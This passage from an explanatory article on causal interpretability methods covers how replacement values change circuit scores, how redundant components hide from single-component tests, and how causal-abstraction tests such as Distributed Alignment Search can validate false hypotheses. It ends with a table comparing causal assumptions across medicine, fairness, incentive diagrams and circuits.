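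The best variable may also depend on what it is used for. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods, but that neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Mueller and colleagues also cite a finding that the place where a fact appears to be stored is not always the best place to edit it.

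### Circuits that fit equally well

Even after the variables are chosen, several circuits may explain a behaviour equally well. If either of two components is enough to produce the behaviour, as in the OR gate, a circuit containing only the first reproduces it perfectly, and so does a circuit containing only the second. The two circuits are the same size and get the same score, so a search program that returns one of them picks it arbitrarily.

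The score depends on what replaces the removed components. Researchers use zero, an average over many prompts, random noise or the value from a baseline prompt, and Mueller and colleagues point out that these choices will uncover different kinds of components. Suppose the outcome is Y = M + N − 8. M is 11 on the treatment prompt, 9 on the baseline prompt and 10 on average, while N is 4, −4 and 0 respectively. On the treatment prompt, replacing M with zero lowers Y by 11 and replacing N with zero lowers it by 4, so M looks more important. N looks more important if the replacements are baseline values, which lower Y by 2 for M and 8 for N, or averages, which lower it by 1 and 4.

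| Replacement | Drop in Y from replacing M | Drop in Y from replacing N |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11 | 4 |
| Average | 1 | 4 |
| Baseline value | 2 | 8 |

M looks much more important than N when we replace their outputs with zero, and much less important when we use the baseline values. There is no interaction here, so the disagreement comes entirely from the choice of replacement value. Using zero measures how much the network relies on M's usual output of about 10, including the part that is the same for every prompt, and it moves M far outside its natural range. Using the baseline value measures how much of the difference between the two prompts passes through M, which is what mediation analysis is used to measure. Only the baseline row adds up to the total effect of 10.

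Real circuits have the same problem. Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite work by Miller and colleagues (2024) and Méloux and colleagues (2026) in which circuit scores varied widely with the replacement method, the type of prompt and the sample of data. They also cite cases where a circuit scored badly even though it overlapped heavily with the known correct one. Mueller and colleagues say that an unsupervised search for variables may have no single correct answer.

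The choice becomes less arbitrary once researchers say what the circuit is for. An engineer who wants to disable a behaviour needs the components whose removal stops it, which in the OR gate means both. Someone who wants a smaller program that reproduces the behaviour can keep either one. Someone explaining how the full network works should report both components and the fact that either is enough. Finding one small circuit that scores well doesn't justify presenting it as *the* mechanism.

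### Redundant parts

The OR gate is an example of overdetermination, in which two causes are both active and either alone would produce the effect. In preemption, a backup cause takes over only when the first is missing, as some of GPT-2's backup heads do. Vaidyanathan and colleagues credit Mueller (2024) with showing how such cases make tests miss important components.

The philosopher David Lewis, as quoted by Mueller and colleagues, held that one event depends causally on another only if it would not have happened without the other. A redundant component in a neural network fails this test because the behaviour continues when the component is removed. Lewis later allowed causes to act through chains of such dependence. As a related remedy, interpretability researchers hold the backup components at their normal values.

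Testing larger groups would help, but it quickly becomes impractical. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Testing pairs may not be enough, because if any one of three components can produce a behaviour, the behaviour continues until all three are removed.

Comparing noising with denoising takes less work than testing groups of components, and the gap between the two results reveals the redundancy, as with the OR gate. Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend using interaction as a guide to where single-component results can mislead, instead of trying to eliminate it.

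This method can also fail. Suppose a behaviour needs B or C, and also needs D or E. All four are on in the treatment run and off in the baseline run.

| Test of B | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Treatment run | Present |
| Baseline run | Absent |
| Restore B in the baseline run | Absent, because D and E are still off |
| Remove B from the treatment run | Present, because C is still on |

The noising effect, the denoising effect and the interaction are all zero for B, and by symmetry for C, D and E. Testing one component at a time would therefore suggest that none of them matters, although together these four produce the whole behaviour. Removing B and C together would stop the behaviour, but the single-component results give no reason to try that pair. Real networks probably contain arrangements like this, because redundancy is common. Mueller and colleagues cite research in which a language model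 maintained its performance after a large share of its neurons was removed.

A zero effect in a single-component test is therefore only weak evidence that the component is unimportant. A large effect does show that the component matters on the prompts tested, provided the activations in the test are close enough to those the network normally produces.

### When a simple graph summarises a network

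Any circuit diagram leaves out most of the network, so researchers need a standard for when a simpler graph is faithful. One standard is causal abstraction, which maps the graph's variables to parts of the network. The graph is faithful if intervening on a variable always has the same result as intervening on the matching part of the network.

Suppose we think a network adds three digits x, y and z by first computing S = x + y. We run it on 1, 2, 3 and on 4, 5, 1, then copy the activations that we believe represent S from the second run into the first. If we are right, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. The share of such swaps that give the predicted output is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

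S may be spread across many neurons, so we may not know which part to copy. Distributed Alignment Search, which Grant and colleagues describe, learns to convert the layer's activations into a new set of numbers, some of which should represent S. It swaps those numbers, converts the result back into activations and runs the rest of the network. Training adjusts the conversion until the swaps give the predicted outputs.

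This freedom to re-express the activations can make a false hypothesis look true. A layer might store only x, y and z, which a later layer adds together. We can still describe the first layer's state by the numbers S, y and z, where S = x + y. In the example, the first run's state is 3, 2, 3. Replacing S with 9 gives 9, 2, 3, which converts back to x = 7, y = 2 and z = 3, and the network outputs 12, as the hypothesis predicts.

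We could instead claim that the network first computes T = y + z, and describe the same layer by x, y and T. The first run's state is then 1, 2, 5. In the second run T is 6, and inserting that value gives 1, 2, 6. This converts back to x = 1, y = 2 and z = 4, so the output is 7, as the second hypothesis predicts. Both hypotheses predict the correct output for every such swap, although the layer has computed neither sum.

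These conversions are linear, so they only add and subtract multiples of the stored numbers. More complicated conversions allow far more hypotheses to pass. According to Grant and colleagues, Sutter and colleagues argued in 2025 that, under certain assumptions, a powerful enough non-linear conversion can match a network to any algorithm. Mueller and colleagues also warn that the trained conversion may learn to do the task itself instead of revealing how the network does it.

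One response is to allow only linear conversions. This rules out many false matches, but it may also miss real variables. For example, Mueller and colleagues cite a network that represents some information by the length of its activation vector, regardless of the vector's direction. No linear conversion can isolate that length.

Testing rival hypotheses at several layers also helps. If a later layer stored only S and z, the hypothesis about S would pass there and the one about T would fail, because that layer would no longer contain y separately. Testing on new inputs is a further check. In an artificial task, Grant and colleagues trained conversions on one group of classes and tested them on another. Conversions that had produced less natural activations in training did worse on the new group, and differences in naturalness accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy. A high score on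 the original inputs therefore doesn't establish that the simpler graph is right.

### Building a model whose effects add up

Another approach is to train a model to follow a simple graph from the start. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma et al., 2026) adds a layer of named concepts to an existing network and trains a new output stage that depends only on those concepts. The aim is to avoid explanations that cite the wrong feature, such as a cardinal's red plumage when its crest determined the classifier's answer.

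They use interventional effects, the same kind that replaced nested counterfactuals in the job-search study. The total effect is:

total effect = direct effect + sum of the concepts' indirect effects + residual interaction

The last term includes every effect that appears only when concepts change together, so the parts always add up to the total effect. The direct effect is zero by construction because the output stage can use only the concepts.

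Training then penalises three things:

- an effect on the output from switching on a concept that should be absent;
- a difference between the correct output and what the active concepts' separate contributions add up to;
- any interaction among the concepts' contributions.

Rountree and colleagues applied the method to aircraft control, a driving game and bird classification. In the driving game, exactly one of "left", "right" and "straight" is active at a time. Switching on "left" while the car is going straight must not change the steering, and switching on "straight" while it is turning left must not change it either. Both edits leave the same two concepts active, so the output stage has to use something other than which concepts are present to tell the two cases apart. No natural input activates both concepts, so this part of the training relies on the kind of unnatural activation that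 Grant and colleagues warn about.

Rountree and colleagues make clear that the measured effects also describe the new model, not the original network. The new output stage learns to imitate the original's performance, but it could reach the same outputs in a different way. The method suits a developer willing to deploy the new model, but it can't explain why an existing language model prefers one job candidate to another.

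### The assumptions compared

The four literatures rely on different assumptions. In the table, "testable" means researchers can check an assumption with the data or experiments they usually have, and "assumed" means they normally have to accept it untested.

Interpretability researchers have the full computational graph, so they need to test whether a smaller circuit summarises it. They can set any activation, but they have to test whether it represents the concept they labelled it with. Fairness researchers can change the name on an application, but they can only imagine changing an applicant's race along with its effects on schooling.

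Medical and fairness researchers can check whether each mediator value occurs among similar people in every group. Path-specific objectives deliberately use unnatural combinations of values. In the ice-cream example, the agent scores its plan to push someone off the path as if that person were still standing there.

Findings about one population of patients or applicants may not hold for another. An incentive diagram describes an optimal agent, so applying it to a trained network assumes that the network learned to act like one. The safety of a path-specific objective also depends on the delicate state being stable. A circuit is much easier to test on new inputs, because running more prompts takes little effort, but Mueller and colleagues note that few studies measure how well circuits generalize.

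| Assumption | Medicine | Fairness | Incentive diagrams | Circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known graph | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Testable |
| Meaningful intervention | Testable for treatments, assumed for many mediators | Testable for names, assumed for race | Testable in simulation | Testable |
| Natural mediator values | Testable | Testable | False by design | Often false |
| No interaction | Testable | Assumed in additive models | Testable in simulation | Often false |
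| Transfer to new inputs | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Testable |
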